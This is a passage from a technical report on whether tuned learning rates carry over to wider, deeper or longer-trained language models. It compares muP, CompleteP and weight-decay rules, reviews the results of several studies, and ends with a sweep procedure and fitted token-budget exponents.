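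The power of −1 may not suit every architecture or training setup. The rule for normalised transformers uses −3/4. Everett and colleagues' main runs all ran for 50,000 steps and used no weight decay. Their additional experiments suggest that the rate should fall faster when larger models also train on more tokens.

### Adding depth

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole network. A deeper model makes more additions, so the same learning rate can change the final vector more. muP has no rule for this effect of depth. Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over reasonably well to deeper models if each layer normalised its input, but not if normalisation came after the addition.

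Later methods scale down what each layer adds. If h is the running vector, F the layer's function and m the depth of the model divided by the depth of the proxy, then

h_new = h + m^(−α)·F(h)

and the hidden learning rate is multiplied by m^(α−1), on top of any change for width. The exponent α lies between 0.5 and 1. Going from four layers to 32 makes m equal to 8:

| α | Each layer's contribution | Hidden learning rate |
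|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Divided by 2.8 | Divided by 2.8 |
| 1 | Divided by 8 | Unchanged |

In both cases, a training step changes each layer's contribution by one-eighth as much as in the proxy. The deeper model has eight times as many layers, so if their changes all point in the same direction, the total change matches the proxy's.

The two options differ in how much each layer's weights change relative to their initial values. With α = 0.5, this relative change shrinks as the model gets deeper, because the learning rate falls but the initial weights don't. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't be lazy* that deep models then approach a "lazy" regime, in which each layer behaves almost like a linear function of its weights and the model wastes much of its depth. They prefer α = 1 and call the resulting rules CompleteP.

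Dey and colleagues tested models from two to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate the same at every depth, and only α = 1 let deeper models consistently reach a lower loss without retuning. In a second test, with 20 tokens per parameter and tuned weight decay, the loss depended much less on the learning rate, though α = 1 still did best. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP reached the same loss as muP with 11.8% less compute when each method used its best shape, and with 34.4% less for a 179-layer model.

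The choice of parameterisation can change which model shape appears best. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a transformer's width should be about 100 times its number of layers. They used the standard parameterisation, and Dey and colleagues argue that this put deeper models at a disadvantage because their hyperparameters were further from optimal. With CompleteP, the best width-to-depth ratio stayed below about 60 for models with up to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, and even a ratio of 10 came close to the lowest loss. The two studies also used different data and token budgets, so poor tuning of the deeper models may not explain the whole difference.

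Mlodozeniec and colleagues started from CompleteP and corrected some of its details, but they disagree with it about α. In their experiments, the learning rate transferred across depth with both α = 0.5 and α = 1, and the largest model did slightly better with 0.5. Their models normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which makes training more stable, but this doesn't explain the disagreement, because the learning rate still transferred with α = 0.5 when they removed the normalisation.

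The choice of ε may also have caused the failure at α = 0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the code released with CompleteP used the same ε for all weights, contrary to the method's own rules. Dey and colleagues have since corrected their code and their published rule for ε, but they still maintain that only α = 1 transfers reliably. Neither group has shown that ε caused the failure, and their experiments also used different data and learning-rate schedules. For a grid that varies depth, α = 1 is the safer choice because it worked in both studies.

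Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned separate settings for 13 types of component, such as embeddings and attention weights, in a model with 50 million parameters. A model with one shared set of values needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. They then carried both sets of values, without retuning, to a run with about 600 times the compute. The separate settings still sped up training, but only by a factor of 1.32. That run also used more tokens, so it relied on additional rules for adjusting the settings to run length, which have their own difficulties.

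### What theory proves

Yang and Hu had earlier shown mathematically that training under muP approaches a well-defined limit as width goes to infinity, and that every layer keeps learning in that limit. In the standard parameterisation at a fixed learning rate, the network's outputs instead grow without bound. Two models wide enough to be close to the muP limit should have similar best learning rates.

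The theory doesn't give a minimum width for the proxy model. For a proxy to be useful, its best learning rate must already be close to the large model's, but its loss must not be, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that such proxies exist, but they had no explanation for why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does.

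Seo and colleagues credit Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof that the learning rate transfers across width in linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them, so the whole network computes a linear function of its input. The proof doesn't cover transformers, which have nonlinear functions in every layer.

The usual derivations also keep the number of training steps fixed while width goes to infinity. Everett and colleagues do this in their analysis and assume a batch of one example, but they trained their models for 50,000 steps at widths of at most 16,384. Even if the scaling rules kept each layer's output changing at the same speed at every width, the best learning rate could still change with width. Kosson and colleagues call the inference from equal speed to an equal best learning rate "a heuristic without guarantees".

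## Checking whether width transfer holds, and why it can fail

Even under the muP scaling rules, the best base learning rate (the rate before adjustment for width) can change as models get wider. Kosson and colleagues trained 20-layer LLaMA-style transformers at five widths from 128 to 2,048, each on about 21 billion tokens. They scaled the learning rates of the hidden and output layers in inverse proportion to width and kept the weight-decay coefficient λ at 0.1. The best base rate rose from 0.008 at width 128 to 0.064 at width 2,048, so a rate tuned only on the narrowest model would have been an eighth of the best rate for the widest. When they raised λ in proportion to width, the best base rate was 0.008 at every width except 512, where it was 0.016.

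With standard weight decay, cutting η for a wider model also weakens the decay, because each step shrinks a weight by a fraction η·λ. With independent weight decay, the shrinkage per step stays the same when the width rules change η. In PyTorch, this requires multiplying λ by the same factor that divides η.

The form of weight decay changed the best learning rate but hardly affected the lowest loss at width 2,048, which was 2.798 with standard weight decay and 2.801 with independent weight decay. The choice therefore matters mainly to people who rely on transfer instead of retuning at every width.

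### How weight decay controls the size of updates

The relative update is the size of one step's change to a weight matrix, divided by the size of the matrix. Kosson and colleagues use this ratio because normalisation layers often cancel the effect of the weights' overall scale, so the same absolute change has less effect on large weights than on small ones.

Let ρ be the typical size of a weight. Suppose that each step adds a change of typical size η, in a direction unrelated to the current weights. Then the squares add:

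ρ²_next = (1 − ηλ)²·ρ² + η²

Weight decay removes about 2ηλ·ρ² per step and the updates add η². The two balance when ρ² = η/(2λ). In this equilibrium the relative update is

η/ρ = √(2ηλ)

The relative update no longer depends on the initial weights, and it depends on the learning rate η and weight decay λ only through their product. At η = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, each step changes the weights by about 4% of their size.

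Now make the model eight times wider:

| Settings of the wide model | η | λ | First relative update, compared with the narrow model | Relative update in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP rate, standard weight decay | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2.8 times smaller | 1.4% (2.8 times smaller) |
| muP rate, independent weight decay | 0.001 | 0.8 | 2.8 times smaller | 4% (the same) |
| Narrow model's settings, unchanged | 0.008 | 0.1 | 2.8 times larger | 4% (the same) |

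The first update shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 rather than eight because the wide model's initial weights are √8, or about 2.8, times smaller. The equilibrium formula is simplified. It assumes a constant learning rate and gradients that are unrelated from step to step, and real weights approach equilibrium sooner than it predicts.

### muP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly

The correct row of the table depends on the alignment ratio, which converts a relative update into a relative change in the layer's output. The muP derivation assumes this ratio grows as the square root of the width, so relative updates should be 2.8 times smaller in a model eight times as wide. Standard weight decay keeps them that much smaller for the whole run.

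Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio during training. It initially depended on width, as assumed, but quickly fell. Halfway through, it was about 1 in every layer at both widths they compared, 128 and 2,048. Under the assumption, it would have been about 45 for most layers of the wide model. Once the ratio is the same at every width, the outputs change at the same speed only if relative updates are also the same across widths, and independent weight decay keeps them the same.

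The ratio falls because batches are large. An update combines contributions from every token in the batch. A token's own contribution aligns fully with its input, while each of the others aligns only by chance and is weaker by a factor of about √n, where n is the width. But a batch of B tokens has B − 1 others, and their random sum grows as √B. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, the other tokens' contributions together are roughly √(1,048,576/2,048), or 23, times as strong as the token's own. The theory behind muP takes width to infinity at a fixed batch size, a limit where this interference vanishes.

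Early in training, the gradients of different tokens point in mostly the same direction, so updates line up well with the inputs at any width. As the gradients become less similar, this alignment starts to depend on width. Meanwhile, recent updates replace the random starting values as the main component of the weights. The weights then line up with the inputs about as well as a new update does, so the ratio of the two alignments settles near 1.

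In a separate experiment, Kosson and colleagues tested this without weight decay. They used an optimiser that holds the weights at a fixed size, so that the learning rate directly determines the relative update, and they applied no width scaling. In runs of 100 steps, the best learning rate fell with width much as muP predicts. In runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, it barely changed with width. The runs differed in more than length, because the 100-step runs used a constant learning rate while the longer ones had a warmup and a decay, and the researchers tuned the embedding learning rate separately for each run length. Even so, the result suggests that a very short proxy run can make width scaling look necessary when a full run doesn't need it.

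Leaving out weight decay has a related effect. The weights keep growing, and after t steps the relative update approaches 1/√t whatever the learning rate. That may be why learning rates transferred fairly well for Everett and colleagues, whose main runs had no weight decay. But when Kosson and colleagues trained without it, the best base rate still rose fourfold between widths 128 and 2,048, and the lowest loss at width 2,048 was slightly worse, at 2.815.

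### muP as a hidden warmup

The table suggests that cutting the learning rate helps by making early updates smaller, even if late updates should be the same size at every width. A wide model with a muP rate and independent weight decay ends up with the same relative updates as one with unchanged settings, but its first update is eight times smaller. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP's scaling of the learning rate works mainly as an extra warmup, which protects wide models during the short period when the alignment ratio is high.

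They tested this by replacing the width scaling with a longer or reshaped warmup. The exponential warmup in the table multiplies the usual learning rate by a factor that starts at 1/16 for the widest model and reaches 1 halfway through training. The "decay-away" warmup starts at the same factor but follows a curve calculated from η·λ.

| Width scaling and warmup | Best rate at width 128 | At 512 | At 2,048 | Lowest loss at 2,048 |
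|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP rates with independent weight decay, 10% linear warmup | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No scaling, 10% linear | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
| No scaling, 50% linear | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No scaling, 10% linear plus exponential | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |
| No scaling, 10% linear plus decay-away | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |

Both specially shaped warmups restored transfer, which supports the warmup explanation. A long linear warmup did not restore it, perhaps because it rises too fast at the start. The plain setup with no scaling had the lowest loss at width 2,048, even though its best learning rate had changed with width. The differences are small and the special warmups had little tuning, but good transfer doesn't guarantee the lowest loss.

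### The embedding-layer explanation

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trace muP's advantage to a different part of the model. They trained 12-layer transformers at eight widths from 128 to 2,048, with 20 learning rates and eight weight-decay values per width. Each run lasted 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

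Their version of the standard parameterisation divides the learning rate of every layer by n. It differs from muP in four ways: its embeddings learn more slowly as width grows, its normalisation layers do too, its output layer starts with larger weights, and its attention scores are scaled by 1/√d instead of 1/d. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these choices.

To compare them, they fitted the losses with a bowl like the one in this report's invented example, letting its floor, its centre and its curvature change smoothly with width. They then calculated three measures:

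- The predictability error is the average squared difference between the measured losses and the fitted bowls. Jagged curves make it large.
- The robustness exponent, κ, describes whether errors in the transferred rate become more or less costly with width.
- The asymptotic loss gap is how much worse the best loss would be at infinite width than under the best parameterisation tested.

The exponent needs a little algebra. Suppose the floor approaches its limit as n^(−α), the best log learning rate approaches its limit as n^(−β), and the curvature changes as n^γ. An error that shrinks as n^(−β) costs the curvature times its square, or n^(γ−2β). Dividing by the loss that further widening could still remove, n^(−α), gives n^κ, where

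κ = α − 2β + γ

If κ is negative, the penalty shrinks faster than the remaining benefit of width. With κ = 0.881, the highest value in the table below, the penalty relative to that benefit grows about sixfold when width grows eightfold.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard, but with a constant embedding rate | Smooth curves; matches muP on all three measures |
| muP, but with the embedding rate falling as 1/n | Unstable training |
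| Standard, but with 1/d in attention | κ becomes positive (0.509) |
| muP, but with 1/√d in attention | κ becomes positive (0.881) |
| Standard, but with a constant rate for normalisation layers | Predictability error about ten times larger, though the best loss at large widths |
| muP, but with that rate falling as 1/n | Almost none |
| Standard, but with smaller initial output weights | Negligible |
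| muP, but with larger initial output weights | Unstable at small widths only |

Before any of these changes, the standard parameterisation did nearly as well as muP on κ and on the loss gap, but its predictability error was about three times as large because runs near the best learning rate were unstable. Surprisingly, a layer that learns too slowly can make training unstable. Kalra and Barkeshli don't fully explain why, but they confirmed the effect by changing the embedding layer's learning rate partway through a run. Raising it early in a standard model removed the instabilities, and lowering it early in a muP model raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2.

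The attention results are harder to interpret. Every model had attention heads of size 64, so the two formulas divide by 8 and by 64 at every width. Switching formulas therefore changed the strength of attention by a constant factor, not how it scales with width, yet it affected transfer. Each configuration was run with only one random seed, and the fits capped the exponents at 2, so the sign of κ is more trustworthy than its size.

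### Whether the two explanations conflict

The two sets of results mostly don't conflict, because each team held constant what the other varied. Kosson and colleagues tuned the embedding learning rate at width 128 and kept it fixed at every width, so their models already had the correction that Kalra and Barkeshli recommend. Kalra and Barkeshli used independent weight decay in their main experiments, keeping η·λ constant across widths. Both sets of results are compatible with a recipe that keeps the embedding rate and η·λ constant and scales the hidden and output rates as 1/n.

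Warmup is another point of agreement. Kalra and Barkeshli's muP loss curves were too noisy for reliable transfer when warmup took 1% to 5% of the run. At 10%, the curves were smoother and their lowest points lined up better.

The papers disagree about how necessary weight decay is. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without any, provided the embedding rate and attention scale followed muP, and they found that weight decay couldn't fix the least stable parameterisations. Their runs were half as long as Kosson and colleagues' and had twice the proportion of warmup. Both differences would make weight decay matter less if Kosson and colleagues are right, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question.

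### A weaker increase in weight decay

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, also find that λ should rise with width, but only as √n. They aim to keep each layer's gain, the size of its output divided by the size of its input, the same at every width. Their proxy for the gain is the top singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input.

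In their LLaMA-style models, the top singular value grew roughly as √(η/λ)·n^0.75 once training reached equilibrium. If η falls as 1/n, this becomes n^0.25/√λ, which stays constant only if λ grows as √n. They train the embeddings and normalisation layers at a constant learning rate with no weight decay, and report that the best learning rate and weight decay then both transfer.

Combining their formula with the equilibrium formula shows what each rule preserves when width grows eightfold:

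| Weight-decay rule | λ multiplied by | Relative update multiplied by | Top singular value multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.35 | 1.68 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2.8 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Independent | 8 | 1 | 0.59 |

No choice of λ keeps both quantities constant. Kosson and colleagues have some evidence that the gain matters less. Their models learned to compensate for smaller attention weights by adjusting the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, which models without such factors may not be able to do. The exponent of 0.75 is an empirical fit, so a team should check the top singular values in its own models before using the √n rule.

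### Other documented failures

Transfer can also fail when a model becomes large enough to memorise its training data. In double descent, test error falls as models grow, rises around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent*, found that the best learning rate for test performance changed sharply as models passed this size, though it was fairly consistent on either side. Weight decay and data augmentation each made transfer more reliable.

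Language models that see each text only once are probably far from this transition, but the risk of reaching it is higher when a small dataset is repeated over many epochs. Whether a learning rate transfers can then depend on whether the researcher uses training or validation loss. In short tests by Seo and colleagues, with about seven passes over a small dataset, the best base learning rate was 1.0 for training loss but 0.1 for validation loss. In image classifiers with independent weight decay, Kosson and colleagues found that as width increased, the best learning rate fell for training loss and rose for validation loss.

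Plain muP transferred well in hybrid transformer–state-space models, even though they fail its coordinate check. More specialised rules, which other researchers had derived for state-space layers, failed. With those rules, the best base rate drifted with width in all six architectures that contained such layers, and the final loss on a larger dataset was 5% to 8% higher than with plain muP at the same rate. Seo and colleagues point out that the derivation assumed a different discretisation from common implementations, and a state that grows with width, which theirs does not. They think AdamW already balances the components by rescaling each gradient, so the extra rules correct for the same thing twice.

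Training wider models on more text can also move the best learning rate. When Kalra and Barkeshli gave every model 20 tokens per parameter, the best base learning rate fell as width increased, even under muP with independent weight decay, and κ rose towards zero as weight decay increased. Wider models also took more steps, so both width and training length varied.

### The case for relying on transfer anyway

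muP can still be a good choice despite these failures. Developers of several openly documented language models, including Falcon-H1 and Command A, have used variants of it. Seo and colleagues found no measurable loss from transferring the learning rate in the architecture of Nemotron-H, a production hybrid model. Lingle (2024) tested muP on models with up to 10 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues cite those tests as evidence that a fixed λ makes transfer worse and that a larger λ can repair it.

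The rate also doesn't need to be very accurate. In a finer sweep by Seo and colleagues, the loss was nearly flat for base rates between 0.5 and 1.5, so a rate could be off by half with little effect on the loss. Kosson and colleagues call muP with independent weight decay a valid and practical method, and dispute only the usual explanation of why it works. If a team's grid is meant to detect large effects, that method and one check at a second width are probably enough.

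### A test to run before relying on transfer

The direct test is to sweep the learning rate at several widths, under the conditions of the planned grid:

1. Choose at least three widths that span a factor of eight or so. Use the grid's own parameterisation, weight decay, batch size, token budget and schedule.
2. Make the runs several times longer than 1/(η·λ) steps, the time over which weight decay takes effect. At a rate of 0.008 and λ = 0.1, that time is 1,250 steps. With a muP rate and standard weight decay, it is 10,000 steps for a model eight times wider.
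3. At each width, try base rates a factor of two apart until the loss rises on both sides of the lowest point. If the lowest point is at the edge of the sweep, the best rate could lie outside it.
4. Repeat the best run and its neighbours with other random seeds.
5. Plot final loss against the logarithm of the base rate, with one curve for each width.

Seo and colleagues summarise the result as a transfer gap:

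gap = (loss of the wide model at the narrow model's best rate − lowest loss of the wide model) / lowest loss of the wide model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wide model reaches a loss of 2.80 at its own best learning rate and 2.83 at the narrow model's best rate. The gap is 1.1%, but if the grid compares datasets whose losses differ by 0.02, an error of 0.03 could reverse their ranking. The gap should be small compared with the effect under study. A gap of zero from a coarse sweep shows only that no other rate in the sweep did better.

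When transfer works, the curves for wider models sit lower, and their lowest points line up vertically. A shift of one step at a single width, like the 0.016 that Kosson and colleagues found at width 512, is probably noise on a flat curve. These patterns are more worrying:

| On the plot | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest points move steadily right as width grows | Weight decay weakens along with the learning rate | Whether η·λ is the same at every width |
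| Lowest points move steadily left | Hidden rates fall too slowly with width, or wider models train for longer | The scaling exponent and the number of steps |
| Curves are jagged near the lowest point | Unstable training | The embedding rate and the length of the warmup |
| Lowest points line up, but the curves get steeper | Small errors in the rate cost more in wide models | The attention scale; a proxy closer to the target width |
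| Training loss lines up, but validation loss doesn't | Overfitting changes with width | The number of epochs and the amount of regularisation |

A steady drift is the easiest of these to repair, because a researcher can fit it and add it to the scaling rule. Kosson and colleagues found that, with standard weight decay, the best base learning rate rose eightfold as width grew sixteenfold from 128 to 2,048, or roughly as n^0.75. Since muP divides the base rate by n, the actual best rate fell only as n^(−0.25), halving over that range. Jagged curves have no steady trend to fit, so researchers have to remove the instability before they can use the sweep to find the best rate.

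## Adjusting the learning rate for a longer run

A learning rate that transfers well across widths can still be wrong for a longer run. At a fixed batch size, training on ten times as many tokens takes ten times as many steps, and the best peak rate usually falls to between a half and a third of its previous value. If a grid of runs varies the token budget but keeps the rate tuned on the shortest runs, extra data will look less useful than it is.

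### Why longer runs favour smaller steps

The gradient from one batch combines a direction that lowers the loss on text in general with noise from the particular text in that batch. Larger steps move the weights further in the useful direction, but they also leave more noise in the weights. A short run needs large steps because it takes so few, but a longer run can move the weights just as far with smaller steps and end up with less noise.

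A simplified formula shows the trade-off. Suppose that after k steps at learning rate η, the loss exceeds its floor by

a/(ηk)^p + b·η

The first term is what the model still has to learn, and the second is the extra loss from noise. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives a best rate proportional to k^(−p/(p+1)). If p is 1, the best rate falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, and if p is ½, as one over the cube root. Real schedules lower the rate towards the end, which removes much of the noise, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it suggests the exponent could differ between training setups, because it depends on how quickly the loss falls with further training.

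muP doesn't solve this problem, because its rules take no account of run length and give the same rate for a short run and a long one.

### Exponents from more than 250 runs

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, measured how the best rate changes with the token budget. They trained GPT-3-style models on web text, with about half a million tokens per batch in nearly all runs. For each model and budget, they tried several learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of the rate, and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a power law for each model:

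| Parameters | Longest run, in tokens | Fitted exponent | Best rate after a tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 800 billion | −0.70 | × 0.20 |
| 125 million | 800 billion | −0.65 | × 0.22 |
| 350 million | 400 billion | −0.38 | × 0.42 |
| 760 million | 200 billion | −0.32 | × 0.48 |
| 1.3 billion | 200 billion | −0.32 | × 0.48 |
| 2.7 billion | 100 billion | −0.42 | × 0.38 |

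A joint fit to the three largest models gave an exponent of −0.32. For models with at least 760 million parameters, Bjorck and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best rate for a short run of D₁ tokens and converting it for a long run of D₂ tokens:

η\*(D₂) = η\*(D₁)·(D₂/D₁)^(−0.32)

The smaller models clearly need a steeper rule, but this may be because they trained on far more tokens per parameter, not because of their size. The smallest model trained on up to 16,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest on 37. Results for the 350-million-parameter model suggest that this ratio matters. Its best learning rate fell by 15% between 50 and 100 billion tokens (an exponent of −0.23) and by 52% between 100 and 400 billion (−0.53). If the decline steepens as a model trains for longer, a learning rate extrapolated from short runs will tend to be too high.

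Tests of the power law partly support this. Bjorck and colleagues fitted it to runs of 25 to 100 billion tokens and predicted the best learning rates for longer runs. For the 125-million-parameter model, the prediction at 400 billion tokens was a third too high. For the 50-million-parameter model, the predictions were 10% to 15% too high at 200 and 400 billion tokens and 10% to 15% too low at 800 billion. Reusing the best rate for 100 billion tokens in the 800-billion-token run would have given an error of more than 250%.

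They also trained the smallest model under muP for 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens, and its best learning rate still fell as the runs got longer. When they instead repeated the same 25 billion tokens for up to four epochs, the best rate fell much as it had with fresh text, so changing the number of epochs also requires adjusting the rate.

### The claim about LLaMA-1

Bjorck and colleagues argue that Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model at too high a learning rate. They trained models of the same architecture on 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and found that the best rates were 0.00034, 0.00028 and 0.00023. Extrapolating to the trillion tokens Meta used gives a best rate of 0.000115, and Meta's rate of 0.0003 was about 2.6 times as high.

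They estimate from the parabola at 100 billion tokens that this raised the loss by at most 0.027. They call this an upper bound because their parabolas got flatter as runs got longer. An increase of 0.027 could still be substantial this late in training. Training on half of the trillion tokens would raise the loss by about as much, according to the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues.

The conclusion is based on a tenfold extrapolation from three token budgets, and no trillion-token run at the lower rate confirms it. Still, it is fairly certain that Meta's rate was too high, because it was already above the best rate for 100 billion tokens, and longer runs needed lower rates in every experiment in the study.

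### Adding steps or enlarging the batch

Each comparison in these experiments kept the batch size fixed, so tokens and steps increased together, and the results can't show which of the two lowers the best learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues separated the two effects while extending their width and depth rules, which they call Complete(d)P, to batch size and run length. When they added steps at a fixed batch size, the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. When they added tokens by enlarging the batch at a fixed number of steps, the best rate hardly changed.

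Their explanation treats training as a random walk with a drift. Suppose noise dominates each gradient. Every AdamW step then adds a random move of typical size η, plus a much smaller move of size η·s in the useful direction. After k steps:

- the random moves add up to about η·√k, because they partly cancel
- the useful moves add up to η·s·k

If k quadruples and η halves, the random part stays the same and the useful part doubles, so the longer run gets further at the same level of noise. Quadrupling the batch size with η and k unchanged also doubles the useful part, because averaging over more text doubles s. This argument shows that the square-root rule keeps the noise constant. The experiments support the hypothesis that constant noise gives the lowest loss, but the argument doesn't prove it.

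Mlodozeniec and colleagues used one dataset and one schedule shape, cosine decay. They expect the transfer to fail at very large batch sizes, where the random-walk approximation no longer holds. If a grid varies the token budget by enlarging the batch, any difference between the runs could come from the batch size rather than the number of tokens.

They describe their square-root rule as consistent with the exponents of −0.3 to −0.7 that Bjorck and colleagues found, but that range is wide enough to fit many other rules. A tenfold increase in tokens halves the learning rate at an exponent of −0.3 and cuts it to a fifth at −0.7.

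### A slight drift in mixture-of-experts models

*Let's Scale Step by Step*, a study led by the Korean company Kakao, appears at first to find that the best learning rate depends much less on run length. The researchers used muP to train two mixture-of-experts models, with 1.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. Such models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so only some of their parameters are active at a time. Between 40 and 100 billion tokens, the best learning rate fell only slightly, and it was nearly the same at both widths.

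This doesn't contradict the other studies, because the longest budget was only 2.5 times the shortest. Over that range, an exponent of −0.32 lowers the rate by 25%, and a square-root rule by 37%. The tested rates were up to three times apart, so the parabola fits could show whether the decline was slower than that only if they located the best rate quite precisely.

The best learning rate declined more clearly in a longer experiment from the same study. The researchers trained a model with 3.3 billion active parameters on about 500 billion tokens, where the best rate was roughly 0.0009. From the trend between 255 and 502 billion tokens, they predicted a best rate of 0.000385 for 10 trillion tokens, which implies an exponent of about −0.28.

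To check the method, they refitted the trend using only budgets up to about 350 billion tokens and predicted the best learning rates near 500 billion. The predictions were only 4.4% too high on average, but this check extrapolates by a factor of less than 1.5, whereas the published prediction extrapolates by a factor of 20. The refitted trend was shallower, with an exponent of about −0.2. Extended to 10 trillion tokens, it would give a learning rate of about 0.0005, a third higher than the published prediction.

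The experiments also differ from the others in ways that could change the exponent. The researchers used the Muon optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. They also kept the learning rate constant after warmup and averaged successive saved copies of the model, instead of finishing a separate run for each token budget. Averaging smooths out noise much as a decay does, but the best rate for these averaged models may differ from the best peak rate for a run that ends with a decay.

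### When the choice of exponent matters

For ten times as many tokens, an exponent of −0.32 multiplies the learning rate by 0.48, and a square-root rule multiplies it by 0.32. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) uses a cube-root rule for mixture-of-experts models. That rule multiplies the learning rate by 0.46, nearly the same as the 0.48 from the −0.32 exponent.

How much the difference costs depends on the curvature of the loss bowl. The invented example in the first section assumed that the loss rises by 0.01 times the square of the error in doublings, and this turns out to be realistic. Losses that Bjorck and colleagues report for their 350-million-parameter model at 100 billion tokens imply a curvature of 0.007, and their estimate for LLaMA-1 implies 0.014. With a curvature of 0.01:

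| Increase in tokens | Gap between the −0.32 and square-root rules, in doublings | Added loss from using the wrong one of the two | Added loss from leaving the rate unchanged, if −0.32 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 10 times | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 100 times | 1.20 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

For a tenfold increase in training text, lowering the rate at all matters more than which rule the designer chooses. If the square-root rule is right, leaving the rate unchanged raises the loss by 0.028 rather than 0.011. These errors are small compared with the benefit of ten times as much text, but they could hide a difference of 0.02 between two training recipes tested at different budgets.

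A designer who doesn't know which exponent applies can choose one halfway between the two, about −0.41. If the true exponent lies between them, the learning rate for a run ten times longer is then off by at most 0.3 doublings, which raises the loss by less than 0.001. For a run a hundred times longer, the choice between the two rules can affect the loss as much as many of the effects researchers study, so it's worth measuring the exponent on a small model. That model should train on about as many tokens per parameter as the target model, in case the exponent depends on this ratio.

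### Fitting one law for size and run length

Some researchers predict the best learning rate from model size and token budget together. Bjorck and colleagues found it to be proportional to N^(−0.23)·D^(−0.32), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They fitted this formula to GPT-3-style models, but it also accurately predicted the best rates for the larger LLaMA-style model. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) got N^(−0.22)·D^(−0.35) for mixture-of-experts models. The similar exponents are encouraging because the two studies used different architectures, datasets and batch sizes, and Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant after warmup instead of using cosine decay.

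In a grid with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters also gets ten times the tokens. The effects of model size and run length multiply, and each law cuts the learning rate to a little over a quarter of its original value. If muP already handles the change in width, the rate should still be multiplied by about 0.45 to 0.48 for the longer run. Kalra and Barkeshli saw a shift in this direction when they gave wider muP models proportionally more text.

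*DeepSeek LLM* (2024), a paper on open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, instead relates the best rate to total compute. Bjorck and colleagues point out that compute combines model size, batch size and training length. A law based on compute alone therefore gives the same rate whether the extra compute goes into parameters or tokens. Under Bjorck and colleagues' law, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the rate by 0.59, while a tenfold increase in tokens multiplies it by 0.48. The difference is fairly small, but with muP, extra width would require no change to the base rate.

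Step Law, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), relates the best learning rate to model size and token budget, as Bjorck and colleagues do. It also makes the best batch size depend on the token budget, so its learning-rate exponent for tokens combines the effects of a longer run and a different batch size. A designer who keeps the batch size fixed shouldn't use that exponent on its own.

### Fitting compared with transferring

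Zhou and colleagues also tested whether fitting a law works better than transferring settings from a proxy. To fit the law, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion total parameters on about 120 billion tokens each and extrapolated each loss curve to 500 billion tokens. To transfer settings, they searched for the best learning rate and initial weight scale on a 2-billion-parameter proxy and converted the results with rules for width, depth, weight decay and run length. They then used each method's settings to train models with 4 and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens.

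Models trained with the fitted learning rate did better at both sizes. After a final decay phase on another 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transferred settings. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that transfer scales less well than many researchers assume. They found that tuning separate rates for embeddings, hidden layers, output layer and expert selection barely improved on a single well-chosen rate. They think modern architectures make separate rates less necessary, particularly because query-key normalisation keeps attention scores from growing out of control. Attention scores calculated without this normalisation grew with width, as muP theory predicts for standard models.

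This combination of transfer rules did worse, but the comparison doesn't show which rule was responsible. Complete(d)P's token rule probably wasn't the main cause, because between 200 and 500 billion tokens the square-root rule and the fitted exponent of −0.35 give learning rates that differ by only 0.2 doublings. Weight decay is a more plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues describe changing it in proportion to the learning rate, whereas Kosson and colleagues found that it should rise as muP lowers the learning rate for wider models. If the proportional rule was also applied to width, it would have made the transferred settings perform worse.

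### What each approach costs

The number of runs depends partly on the schedule. With a cosine decay, each combination of learning rate and token budget needs its own run. With a constant rate, researchers can save copies of the model along the way and use a single run to estimate the loss at many budgets. These are rough minimum costs, assuming sweeps of about five rates:

| Approach | Tuning runs | Where it is likely to extrapolate badly |
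|---|---|---|
| Published exponent | 5, at one short budget | Very small models; far more tokens per parameter than in the original experiments |
| Exponent fitted on one model, with finished runs | 15, at three budgets | Budgets far beyond the longest run, if the exponent steepens |
| Exponent fitted on one model, with constant-rate runs | 5 | The same, and runs that end with a decay |
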